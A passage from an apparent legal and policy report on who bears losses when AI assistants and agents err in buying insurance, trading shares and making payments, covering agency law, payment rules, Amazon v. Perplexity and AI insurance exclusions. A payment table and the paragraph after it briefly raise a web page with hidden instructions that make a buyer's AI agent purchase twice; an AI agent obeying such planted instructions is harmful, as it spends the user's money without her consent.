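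A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have suited him better. The European Commission put it forward in 2022 to help people bring ordinary fault-based claims over AI, including claims for financial loss where national law allows them. In some cases courts would have presumed that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI's output, making such claims easier to prove. The directive would not have created a duty to give good advice. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it was withdrawing the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

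Europeans therefore depend on national law, which varies widely. French law is fairly open to claims for financial loss caused by carelessness, while German law is much stricter unless the parties have a contract. EU rules on unfair contract terms can block some clauses that American courts would enforce. OpenAI uses separate terms for users in the EU, Switzerland and the UK.

English law might give the homeowner his best chance. Since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), a person who takes responsibility for a statement can be liable for financial loss if the statement was careless. The bank in that case escaped liability because it had given its opinion "without responsibility". But in *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), a surveyor who had valued a modest house for the buyer's lender could not rely on a similar disclaimer. The judges thought it unreasonable to put the risk on an ordinary buyer who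 would predictably trust the valuation, when the surveyor could insure against mistakes. A buyer could make a similar argument against the company behind an AI assistant, although the surveyor was a paid professional who had agreed to value that particular house. No English court has yet ruled on this argument.

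## When the buyer's own AI agent makes the purchase

The homeowner who trusted an assistant's $300,000 estimate bought the policy himself, but he could have told an AI agent to find an insurer, fill in the application and pay. The AI agent might then choose the wrong policy, buy it twice or give the insurer a wrong answer about the roof. American law generally treats such mistakes as the buyer's own.

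### Why the AI agent's act counts as the buyer's

Suppose a buyer asks a friend to get him an insurance policy for up to $2,000 a year, and the friend signs him up for one that costs $5,000. The contract usually doesn't bind the buyer unless he led the insurer to believe that the friend could spend that much. The friend may owe the insurer compensation for claiming authority he didn't have. These rules come from agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others.

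The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American law, states that a computer program cannot be a legal agent. It treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions in a way nobody foresaw. If the homeowner's AI agent buys the $5,000 policy, the homeowner is in much the same position as if he had clicked on the wrong policy himself.

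The rule can also work against companies. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a federal appeals court held an insurer to a lapsed car policy that its computer had mistakenly reinstated. The judges blamed the people who had given the computer its instructions.

Two statutes confirm that software can make a binding contract. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999. Under section 14, one party's program can form a contract with a human or with another party's program, even if no human reviewed what the two programs did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers New York too, and it expressly applies to insurance. Section 101(h) prevents anyone from rejecting a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, so long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Both laws use "electronic agent"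 to mean software that acts without human review, not an agent in the legal sense.

A buyer could argue that these laws were meant for simpler machines. UETA's official comments assume that a program only follows its preset programming, but add that courts may interpret the definition of "electronic agent" differently if programs learn to act autonomously. No court seems to have done so for a consumer's purchase.

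In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades made by software. After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program sold at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that B2C2 could not profit from an obvious mistake. The majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the program, found that he had not foreseen the mistake, and upheld the trades. That test suits a program whose actions all follow from its code, but it could be hard to apply to a buyer who tells an AI agent to "get me good home insurance", because the buyer has written no rules for a court to examine.

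Attribution matters most when the AI agent fills in the insurance application. If it tells the insurer that a 25-year-old roof is five years old, the insurer may be able to cancel the policy after a fire and pay nothing. New York law allows this for a material misstatement even if the customer made it innocently. Courts in many states stop an insurer from relying on a false answer that its own licensed agent wrote on the form, but this doesn't protect a buyer whose own AI agent wrote the answer.

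### The right to undo an error

UETA does let people undo some mistakes. Suppose the woman by the river visits an insurer's website to buy a flood policy for $900 a year, but mistakenly clicks on one that costs $2,500. The site charges her card without showing her a summary or letting her go back. She notices that evening, tells the insurer at once and makes no claim on the policy. Under section 10 she can undo the purchase, and the insurer's terms cannot take that right away.

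If her AI agent makes the same mistake on the same website, section 10 doesn't help her. It protects an individual who made an error "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person", but she made no error and dealt only with her own agent. The section could even be used against her. A private seller who typed $1,900 instead of $19,000 when selling a car to her AI agent could undo the sale if the agent gave him no chance to correct the figure.

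The buyer might reply that the AI agent belongs to its provider, such as OpenAI, and that she made her error when instructing it. But section 10 would then let her undo only something she had agreed with OpenAI, and her contract for the policy is with the insurer.

UETA leaves all other errors to the ordinary law of mistake. When only one side made a mistake, that law mostly helps them if the other side had reason to know about it, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. An insurer that receives 40 identical applications in a minute has reason to know something is wrong, but one that receives a single order for its $2,500 policy doesn't.

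A buyer whose AI agent chooses the wrong home insurance may not need to prove that anyone is liable, because customers can usually cancel a policy and recover most of the unused premium. British consumers also have at least 14 days to withdraw from most policies they buy online. Cancelling helps only if she notices the mistake before a flood or other loss. People who buy shares have no similar right to return them.

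### Trading through an AI agent

Investors have gone furthest in letting AI agents act for them. Miczulski's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* reports that the brokerage Public introduced AI agents on 31 March 2026 and that the trading app Robinhood followed on 27 May. Robinhood launched a credit card for AI agents the same day. SoFi and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released their own versions in June.

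A Robinhood customer opens a separate account, funds it and connects an AI agent from another company. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI systems use external services. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the AI agent can then see the portfolio and buying power and place orders.

Robinhood reported that nearly 100,000 customers had opened these accounts by the end of the second quarter and held just over $100 million in them. That averages about $1,000 each, so most customers were probably experimenting. Finder has since reported about 200,000 accounts and more than $1.6 billion in trades.

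Suppose a man with $60,000 in his account tells his AI agent to buy $1,000 of a company's shares, which trade at $50. The agent should buy 20 shares, but it buys 1,000 for $50,000. By the time he notices, the price has fallen 6% and he has lost $3,000. He would have lost $60 on the order he wanted, so the mistake cost him $2,940.

Exchanges can cancel trades at clearly erroneous prices, but the buyer paid the market price. The AI agent's provider may cap its liability at a few hundred dollars, as the large assistants' terms do. He could still pursue the broker, but Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* disclaims responsibility for nearly everything he might complain about. The company does not guarantee that an AI agent's output is accurate, complete or suitable. It says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents", and that customers assume all the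 risk of the orders.

### What a broker owes on an order it only carries out

These disclaimers matter less than they seem to, because a broker that only carries out orders owes the customer few duties. Regulation Best Interest applies only when the broker makes a recommendation, and there usually isn't one if the customer or his software chooses the trade.

State law is similar. In *de Kwiatkowski v. Bear, Stearns* (2002), a wealthy currency speculator blamed his broker for not adequately warning him about the risks of huge bets on the dollar. A jury awarded him $111.5 million, but the federal appeals court in New York overturned the verdict because a broker who doesn't control a customer's account normally has no continuing duty to advise the customer or monitor his positions.

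A broker must still seek the best reasonably available price and review customers before letting them trade options. Neither duty helps the man who bought 1,000 shares, since his order was for shares and went through at a fair price. He would have a claim if Robinhood had received an order for 20 shares and bought 1,000, because that would be the broker's own mistake.

The more of the AI a broker supplies, the weaker its argument becomes. On 29 September, Robinhood announced AI agents inside its own app. Customers choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). Robinhood offers the models, provides the tools and advertises that the AI agent comes ready to review a portfolio and trade. Its page still describes the product as a way to connect a "third-party AI agent". If one of these AI agents urges a customer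 to buy a particular share, it is much easier to argue that the broker made a recommendation.

A disclaimer would not defeat that argument, because federal securities law voids any contract term that waives a broker's duties under the Securities Exchange Act. Regulators have also questioned whether Robinhood merely carries out orders. Massachusetts accused it of using game-like features and lists of popular shares to encourage inexperienced customers to trade, and Robinhood paid $7.5 million in 2024 to settle. That case concerned the app's design, not AI advice, but an AI trading agent would influence customers far more than a list of popular shares.

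In practice, the brokers' controls protect customers better than the law does. Robinhood keeps the AI agent's money in a separate account and, by default, asks the customer to approve each trade. Miczulski reports that Coinbase lets customers limit trade size and spending, and that Public requires customers to approve an AI agent before it goes live. If the man had put only $2,000 in the account, an ordinary cash order for $50,000 would have failed. An approval screen showing "1,000 shares, $50,000" might also have stopped him. But if he had approved the order without looking, he would have found it even harder to blame anyone else.

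### The letter to the SEC

Eight House Democrats, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, asked the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, about these products on 23 June 2026. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026), contains 13 questions. The most important for a customer who has lost money are:

- Does a customer's use of a third-party AI agent change or remove any of the broker's obligations, including those under Regulation Best Interest?
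- What obligations and liability do AI developers have when their AI agents trade for retail investors?
- When must an AI agent or its developer register as a broker or investment adviser?
- Must AI agents, or the companies that provide them, act in the user's best interest and disclose conflicts?

The members also asked whether the SEC had approved any of these products, and whether it had required safeguards such as order size limits, transaction logs and a process for customer disputes. They warned that AI agents trained on similar data might all make the same trades, and asked whether the SEC needed new powers from Congress.

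They requested written answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reported that the SEC had published none as of 13 August, and no public reply seems to have appeared since. This isn't very surprising, because the letter came from members of the minority party, who could not compel an answer, and agencies sometimes reply to such letters privately.

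Atkins had given a partial answer in a May speech, saying that regulated firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy. The blog points out that this principle settles the easy case, in which a broker builds its own AI agent. If a customer connects an outside company's agent to a brokerage account, it is unclear who has "deployed" it. Robinhood's newer product falls somewhere between these two cases, so it should be a good test of how far Atkins's principle extends.

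### Disputing the payment

People who buy something by mistake often ask their bank or card company for the money back. US rules protect buyers well against theft and billing errors, but poorly against mistaken purchases by their own AI agents.

For debit cards and most electronic transfers, federal Regulation E covers "unauthorized" transfers. A transfer does not count as unauthorized if the customer gave the person who made it the means of access, unless the customer has told the bank that the person no longer has permission. The official commentary applies this even when the person exceeds their authority, as when a relative borrows a debit card to withdraw $100 and takes $500. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Goodwin, the same position is largely settled for AI. A user who hands over credentials is responsible for what follows, unless the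 bank had notice of a revocation or breached its own security procedures.

For credit cards, a separate rule, Regulation Z, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised only if it is by another person who lacks actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder receives no benefit from it. A buyer who gave an AI agent the card number will have difficulty showing that its purchase was unauthorised. If software is only a tool, no other person used the card. If a court treated the AI agent like a human helper, it would probably find at least apparent authority.

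Suppose the woman by the river asks her AI agent for one flood policy at $900 and later finds two charges of $900 on her statement:

| What happened | If she paid by credit card | If she paid by debit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used her card number for the second charge | She owes at most $50 | She owes at most $50 if she reports a stolen card within two business days, and more if she delays |
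| The insurer charged her twice for one policy | The card company must correct the billing error if she writes within 60 days of the statement | The bank must investigate and correct the error |
| Her AI agent ordered two policies | She probably owes both charges | She probably owes both charges |
| She had told the bank that the AI agent's permission was over | She probably owes nothing for the second charge | She owes nothing for the second charge |
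| A web page contained hidden instructions that made the AI agent buy again | Unsettled | Unsettled |

Duplicate purchases are the most worrying of these, because paying twice was among the most common failures when Chen and colleagues tested AI agents with simulated sellers. Her statement would look the same whether the insurer or the AI agent had made the mistake, so she would need the AI agent's records to tell which rule applied. If she had confirmed each purchase with a face scan, as ChatGPT Wallet requires, she would have authorised both charges herself.

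In the hidden-instructions case, the buyer can reasonably argue that she never gave the fraudster access to her account. The bank would reply that she gave access to the AI agent, which placed the order.

Buyers have less protection on larger purchases. Regulation E excludes transfers whose main purpose is to buy regulated securities, so the man with 1,000 unwanted shares is not covered. It also excludes the bank wires that people commonly use to pay for a house. State commercial law governs those wires, and the customer generally bears the loss if they authorised the wire, or if the bank accepted it in good faith after following a reasonable security procedure. A buyer whose AI agent wires a deposit to the wrong seller could therefore lose the money permanently.

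British protection also varies with the payment method, and credit cards offer the most, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2026). For purchases above £100 and up to £30,000, the card company shares liability if the seller misrepresents the goods or breaks the contract. But a seller who supplies exactly what the AI agent ordered has done neither. The blog warns that consumer, payment and product law may all fail to cover losses from AI-driven fraud, because tests such as deception and reasonable care assume that a human made the decision.

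The buyer's remaining claim is against the company that runs the AI agent, which is where Goodwin thinks the real legal risk lies. If the woman had set a limit of one policy and the AI agent exceeded it, she could argue that the company broke its promise to follow her settings, though its terms may cap what she recovers.

*When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, from the British law firm Ashfords, suggests asking whether the AI agent acted within the substance of its authority. This seems fairer than asking only whether the user handed over a card number. Users would not trust AI agents if they had to bear the risk of every payment their settings technically allowed, and useful products might become uneconomic if providers had to pay for every surprising result. The test would also help the man who asked for $1,000 of shares, because no sensible reading of his instruction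 allowed a $50,000 order. However, American payment rules do not currently use this test.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first federal appeals court to consider AI agents that shop on other companies' websites also treated them as tools. The AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop for users inside their own Amazon accounts. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law, alleging that the assistant did not identify itself as AI and broke Amazon's terms of service. On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California blocked the assistant from the site, reasoning that users' permission did not matter without Amazon's, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

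The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August, finding that users, rather than Perplexity, were accessing Amazon's computers. The judges wrote that however advanced the assistant is, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for using AI agents.

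The ruling makes it harder for a website to use hacking law against a company whose AI agent shops with its users' permission, but it does not give AI agents a right to use any site. The court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. An insurer or broker could likewise ban outside AI agents in its terms, and a customer who used one anyway would be the one breaking the contract.

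The court also did not decide who pays when an AI agent buys the wrong thing. It expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims such as negligence. The decision was preliminary, and the case has gone back to the trial judge.

Perplexity won because the court attributed the assistant's actions to its users, and a provider could try the same argument against a user who had lost money. But a person can be responsible for using a tool and still have a claim against the company that made it badly. Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, expects courts to examine what providers do to help their users, and thinks some providers may do enough to become the legally relevant actor. A provider that runs the AI agent on its own servers and has it choose the seller would be closer to being that actor than one that supplies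 a browser.

### Liability and confirmation in the UK

In Britain, Mills considered the same problem from the side of the financial firm that receives an AI agent's order. Britain has no register of companies that operate AI agents and no standard way for a customer to give an agent limited authority over their finances. So a firm may not know whose AI agent has applied for a loan, or whether the customer allowed it to.

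A review for the FCA concludes that firms will probably require human confirmation at every step if they cannot clearly allocate liability for losses caused by a third party's AI agent. They would do this to protect themselves, rather than rely on permission the customer gave the agent in advance.

Requiring the customer to approve each form and transfer would be a reasonable response to the uncertainty. It would catch many wrong amounts and duplicate orders, and it would give the firm a record if the customer complained. But it would also remove much of the benefit of an AI agent that could switch the customer to a better savings account every month. People who never get round to switching might ignore the approval requests too.

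Confirmation can also weaken the buyer's claim. If the woman by the river approved five screens while her AI agent bought a policy without flood cover, the insurer would have five records that she had agreed to it.

Mills wants the FCA to lead work on a framework for identifying AI agents, recording what their owners have allowed and clarifying who is accountable. He recommends building the standards into Open Finance, a British project for sharing customers' financial data securely between firms. He acknowledges that Open Finance may develop more slowly than AI agents spread.

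In research for the review, 67% of consumers were highly concerned about a lack of protection if AI in financial services went wrong, according to *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields. Freshfields notes that customers may not know whether to blame the financial firm, the company behind the model, the platform or the AI agent acting for them. Mills recommends that the FCA work through the effects on redress with the Treasury, the Financial Ombudsman Service and the Financial Services Compensation Scheme. For now, a customer can complain to the ombudsman about the authorised firm, but the ombudsman may find that the firm did nothing wrong if it did exactly what the AI agent asked.

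## Which insurance policies pay for AI errors

If the New York homeowner wins $198,200 from the agency that trusted a faulty quoting tool, he will probably collect it from the agency's errors-and-omissions insurer, because a small agency may not have that much money. Whether the insurer pays depends on the policy's wording, most of which insurers wrote before chatbots were common.

### How a professional policy decides a claim

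A professional policy usually covers the agency and its staff, but only for mistakes in the professional services that the policy defines. In 2008, an Illinois appeal court considered a policy that covered negligent acts, errors and omissions in serving others as a licensed insurance agent. The court held that sending out advertisements for health insurance was not such a service, according to *Advertising Is Not a Professional Service under Insurance Agents and Brokers Policy* (2009), a law firm newsletter.

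Most professional policies are "claims-made", which means that the policy in force when the client makes the claim applies, even if the agent made the mistake years earlier. Suppose the homeowner bought his cover in 2025 and the house burned down in 2028. If the agency's insurer added an AI exclusion at the 2027 renewal, the agency has no cover for its 2025 mistake.

The cost of defending a claim may also reduce the policy's limit, as it does under Tokio Marine HCC's *Insurance Agents Professional Liability* (2017), a specimen policy. If the agency has $250,000 of cover and its lawyers cost $80,000, only $170,000 remains for the homeowner, $28,200 less than he won. A long dispute over whose software was wrong would leave him even less.

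Finally, the insurer looks for exclusions and checks what the agency said in its application. Tokio Marine HCC relies on those statements when it issues its policy. If an agency said it did not use AI while an employee was pasting clients' details into ChatGPT, its insurer has a reason to contest the claim.

### Applying the wording to AI

Suppose an agency's chatbot tells the homeowner that $300,000 is enough. The insurer could argue that the answer was not a service by a licensed agent, because software holds no licence. That argument is fairly weak, because the agency is licensed and offers the chatbot as part of its service. It would not apply at all if a licensed employee had reviewed the answer and passed it on. *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, a guide from the large insurer Chubb, still advises insurance buyers to check whether their policy's definition of professional services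 includes AI errors.

Paige Cheasley of the insurance broker Gallagher expects professional policies to cover AI errors. In *When AI gets it wrong, the company holds the bag* (Urosevic, 2026), she compares an AI error to a mistake in an Excel spreadsheet and says a policy shouldn't necessarily exclude a wrong result just because AI helped produce it.

The result changes if the agency also licenses its quoting tool to other agencies for $300 a month. If one of those agencies has an underinsured client and seeks reimbursement, its complaint is about the software. Selling software is even further from an insurance agent's professional services than advertising insurance was in the Illinois case. The agency would need technology errors-and-omissions cover, which protects against claims that a company's technology products or services failed. Insurers design this cover for vendors and developers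 of AI tools, not for the businesses that use them, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. A business that does both kinds of work may need both policies.

Suppose a start-up without a licence runs an insurance assistant and has only general liability insurance, the basic policy that most businesses buy. That policy covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation. It would not pay the homeowner, because his loss is purely financial. Unless the start-up has $198,200 of its own, he could win in court and still collect very little.

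Insurance matters less if the AI provider is a large company. OpenAI had reportedly secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the think tank CSIS. That is small beside the copyright claims against OpenAI, but the company could compensate one homeowner without insurance, and his difficulty would be proving that it is liable.

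### The general liability exclusions

Insurers long covered AI losses unintentionally because their policies didn't mention AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this "silent AI" coverage to insurers' accidental coverage of hacking losses 20 years ago, before they excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard forms for US insurers, introduced optional AI exclusions for general liability in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three:

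- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 excludes only the personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the separate cover for products and completed work.

The definition in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, includes any machine-learning model that is trained on data and can create content or responses. Chatbots meet this definition, but a simple calculator that multiplies floor area by a building cost does not, because it isn't trained on data.

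These forms would make little difference to the homeowner, because general liability insurance did not cover his kind of loss even without them. They matter more to people who say a chatbot physically harmed them or their families, such as Megan Garcia or the man suing OpenAI over his pulmonary embolism. If a small company had made the chatbot, the company's general liability policy might be their main source of compensation.

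News reports often blur the distinction between general liability and professional cover. On 23 April 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. CSIS says the requests were to exclude AI-related damages from "corporate insurance policies", which seems to include professional cover. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* specifies that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers had asked to exclude AI from general liability policies. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests.

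Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurers' filings, found a lower approval rate of just over 41%, with less than 1% rejected, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* from Big “I”, the insurance agents' trade association. The two counts may be compatible if regulators had not yet decided most of the filings Insuraviews tracked, because they would then have approved nearly all of those they had decided. Regulators' reasons for rejecting filings included overly broad wording, missing or inadequate definitions of generative AI, and conflicts with new state AI laws.

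Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. CSIS reports that AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no plans to use it. Even so, adoption is moving quickly. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that 2,369 state-level filings of generative AI exclusions were in force by 31 July, up from none in mid-2025. That count covers the standard policies that building contractors carry, so it is weak evidence about coverage for insurance agents or financial advisers.

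### Exclusions in professional policies

An AI exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley would hurt the homeowner. Insurance Journal reports that Berkley introduced this "absolute" exclusion in 2025 for directors-and-officers, errors-and-omissions and fiduciary liability policies. *Spotlight*, published by the large insurance broker Lockton, lists employment practices cover instead of errors and omissions, so an agency insured by Berkley would need to check its own policy to see whether the exclusion applies.

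The exclusion applies to claims arising from any "actual or alleged" use of AI, including a policyholder's failure to spot AI-generated content from someone else. An agent who took the $300,000 figure from an AI tool would have no cover. Even a false allegation could be enough, so a client's lawyer who blames AI in the complaint might leave the client unable to collect from the insurer. The agency would still owe the homeowner $198,200, but he could collect only as much as the agency could pay from its own funds.

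Some exclusions also remove the insurer's duty to defend the claim. *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) analyses one that applies to claims related "in whole, or in part" to any use of AI. An agency with that clause would have to pay its own lawyers as well as any damages. Some regulators have rejected AI exclusions because they remove the duty to defend, according to Big “I”.

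AI exclusions still seem to be rare in professional policies. Brokers told Insurance Insider US in May 2026 that most errors-and-omissions policies did not mention AI. They had seen sweeping exclusions for lawyers, architects and medical facilities, and the insurer Hamilton had been adding them to professional policies since 2024. But one underwriter had seen none for financial institutions. Cheasley had seen no specific AI exclusions by June, and Lockton calls them "the exception". Of the roughly 13,900 exclusions of all kinds that Insuraviews counted by line of business in early 2026, only 342 were for professional liability.

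The brokers who spoke to Insurance Insider US did not expect this to last, and one thought a single large refused claim would lead businesses to demand explicit cover. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were spreading through errors-and-omissions policies as well as general liability. For now, an insurance agency or adviser that uses AI is probably covered for the AI's mistakes, but should check every renewal for new exclusions.

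### What insurers sell instead

A business that wants to be certain it is covered for AI errors can buy an endorsement, which is an addition to a policy it already has. Counterpart sells one that covers errors made by a firm's own AI tools and by other companies' tools, according to InsuranceNewsNet. This would suit an agency that relies on a quoting tool. The article lists insurance agents and financial advisers among the professionals already facing disputes over AI.

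Other endorsements cover much less. QBE covers fines under the EU's AI Act, but only up to 2.5% of the policy limit, according to Tom's Hardware. On a $1 million policy, the most it would pay is $25,000, and none of that would go to a client.

Technology errors-and-omissions policies are still the natural choice for companies that sell AI tools, but some insurers now refuse to cover AI-generated output under them, according to *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a guide by the law firm Fenwick. PYMNTS reports that several companies also sell stand-alone AI policies, with limits from $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. The table draws on CSIS, Lockton and Tom's Hardware.

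| Seller | What it covers | Limit or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| AXA XL (endorsement to a cyber policy) | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, not users of services such as ChatGPT |
| Chubb (endorsement) | Certain AI incidents | Excludes events that could cause widespread incidents at once |
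| Munich Re (stand-alone) | Losses when an AI system misses an agreed performance target | The insurer and the customer set the target in advance |
| Armilla (stand-alone) | Model errors, false output, regulatory violations | Up to $25 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (stand-alone) | AI liability | Up to $50 million |
| Testudo (stand-alone) | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | Aimed at medium-sized and large companies |
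| Mayflower (policy on top of existing cover) | AI claims that a company's directors', employment or errors-and-omissions insurer has denied | Works only with existing policies |

Armilla's chatbot cover includes a warranty, which pays if the chatbot operates outside agreed limits and causes a financial loss. Under an ordinary errors-and-omissions policy, the customer would first have to sue the technology company, as Michael Giuliano of the broker McGill and Partners explains in GARP (2025). The warranty could therefore get money to an agency faster. The homeowner would still need to claim against the agency, because he is not a party to the warranty.

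Insurers have no standard test for AI agents. Munich Re evaluates systems itself and has insured the performance of an AI tool that screens mortgages. Lockton says some insurers ask which AI tools a company has approved, who may use them, how it trains staff and what is in its vendor contracts. An adviser quoted in Andrews's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* has seen insurers look for human review of AI-assisted messages to clients and for logs of AI output, though he could not confirm that these were decisive. Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in October, plans to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

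Older policy wording can also leave AI agents uncovered. CSIS cites advice to check how cyber and technology policies define "user", because an insurer might not cover what an AI agent does on its own if the word means only an employee or contractor. ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

### Why AI errors are hard to price

Insurers base premiums on past claims, but AI has produced few useful ones. Known losses range from the C$812 that Air Canada paid to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and neither helps an insurer estimate what bad advice about home insurance will cost. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025, and most answers were based on opinion rather than data, according to CSIS.

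Li, an actuary, points out in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that AI agents leave a thin audit trail and may behave differently when given the same task twice. An insurer that receives 50 complaints about one AI agent may be unable to tell whether the agent made 50 separate mistakes or has one flaw that will produce 500 more.

The hardest problem is that one flaw can affect many buyers. Suppose 1,000 people want investment advice, and bad advice costs each person who gets it $20,000, a little more than the man with the house deposit lost. In the first case, each person consults a different human adviser, who has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. In the second, they all use the same AI assistant, which has a 1% chance of a flaw that misleads everyone. The expected loss is the same:

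1,000 × 1% × $20,000 = $200,000

The human advisers will make about ten mistakes in total, give or take about three. The chance of more than 20 is about 0.15%, so an insurer with $400,000 can almost always pay every claim. An insurer that covers the assistant has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of owing $20 million.

Somebody has to provide that $20 million in advance and will want a return on it. If the insurer charges the expected loss plus 8% of the extra money it must hold, the premiums are:

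- Human advisers: $200,000 + 8% × ($400,000 − $200,000) = $216,000, or $216 a buyer.
- AI assistant: $200,000 + 8% × ($20,000,000 − $200,000) = $1,784,000, or $1,784 a buyer.

Making the assistant safer would hardly lower the premium. If the chance of the flaw fell to 0.2%, a fifth of the human error rate, the premium would still be about $1,637 a buyer, because the insurer would still need the $20 million.

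This example exaggerates the difference between AI assistants and human advisers. An assistant rarely gives everyone the same wrong answer, and human advisers share errors too, as when a large firm recommends the same bad fund to all its clients. An insurer can also spread the cost of holding money for AI claims by using the same money to back unrelated risks, such as hurricanes. But thousands of businesses build their tools on a handful of models, so one flaw could cause losses at many of the companies an insurer covers. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, says insurers cannot afford a mistake that becomes "1,000 or 10,000 losses". With 10,000 buyers, the flaw in this example would cost $200 million, four times the largest stand-alone limit in the table.

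The kind of purchase also affects how quickly claims arrive. If an assistant told 1,000 homeowners to buy too little insurance, most of them would lose nothing, because few houses burn down in any year. The claims would arrive slowly, and the provider might find the flaw and warn people first. But if a wildfire or flood hit many of the homes at once, the claims would arrive together, and the provider would lose that time to act.

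Professional policies commonly treat claims from the same or related mistakes as a single claim, which also leaves buyers with less when many of them are harmed by the same error. If the assistant belonged to an advisory firm with $1 million of cover and little money of its own, the 1,000 clients would share that $1 million. Each would get at most $1,000 of the $20,000 they had lost, and less after the firm's legal fees.

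## Proposals for making someone answerable

Liability insurance usually pays only when somebody is liable, and buyers' claims are weakest when the assistant or AI agent came from an unlicensed company. Lawmakers, regulators and academics have proposed several ways to strengthen those claims. The proposals differ in who would pay, which errors would be covered, what the buyer would have to prove and how much the protection would cost.

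Two cases make the proposals easier to compare. The New York homeowner lost $198,200 because a general-purpose AI assistant told him that $300,000 would rebuild his house. Another man tells his own AI agent to put $50,000 into a cheap fund that tracks the whole American stock market, and it buys a similarly named fund that holds only technology shares. By the time he notices, the technology fund has fallen 30% and the broad fund 10%, so the mistake has cost him $10,000. Today both men would probably bear nearly all of their losses.

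### Licensing the provider

A state could require a licence from any provider whose assistant gives tailored advice on a purchase. Caspi, Felber and Gillis argue in *Generative AI and the Future of Financial Advice Regulation* that a registered firm is responsible for a robo-adviser, but nobody is clearly liable when people ask a general chatbot for financial advice. They doubt that disclaimers are enough, because the tools are personal and persuasive and many users have no other adviser. They go a little far in suggesting that nobody responsible can be identified, since a user knows which company runs the assistant. But no rule makes that company the user's adviser.

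Caspi and colleagues also consider banning chatbots that cannot meet the existing rules, but expect it would be almost impossible to prove whether a model complies. This is a serious problem for a regulator who inspects models in advance, but it matters less in a lawsuit over one answer, because an experienced insurance agent can say whether $300,000 was a careless figure.

If New York licensed the provider as an insurance broker, the homeowner could argue, as Deborah Voss did, that it had assured him his cover was enough. The licence would not guarantee payment, because New York does not require brokers to carry errors-and-omissions insurance. If the provider of the other man's AI agent had to register as an investment adviser, it would owe him a fiduciary duty and would struggle to explain why it ignored the fund he named, but he would probably still have to arbitrate the $10,000 dispute.

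The licences proposed in Congress would cover AI models rather than the advice they give. A 2023 framework from Senator Blumenthal's office would have required developers to test models before release and report incidents as conditions of a licence. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A regulator looking for dangerous capabilities is unlikely to notice that a model underestimates building costs. Britain could get closer to licensing advice if the FCA acts on the perimeter review that Mills recommended.

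### New York's bill on chatbots that pose as professionals

The original text of New York's S7263 would have let injured users sue for actual damages, and for legal fees if the violation was wilful, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. Its sponsor, Gonzalez (2026), argued in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* that people should have the right to seek damages if a chatbot claims to be a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional and gives harmful advice.

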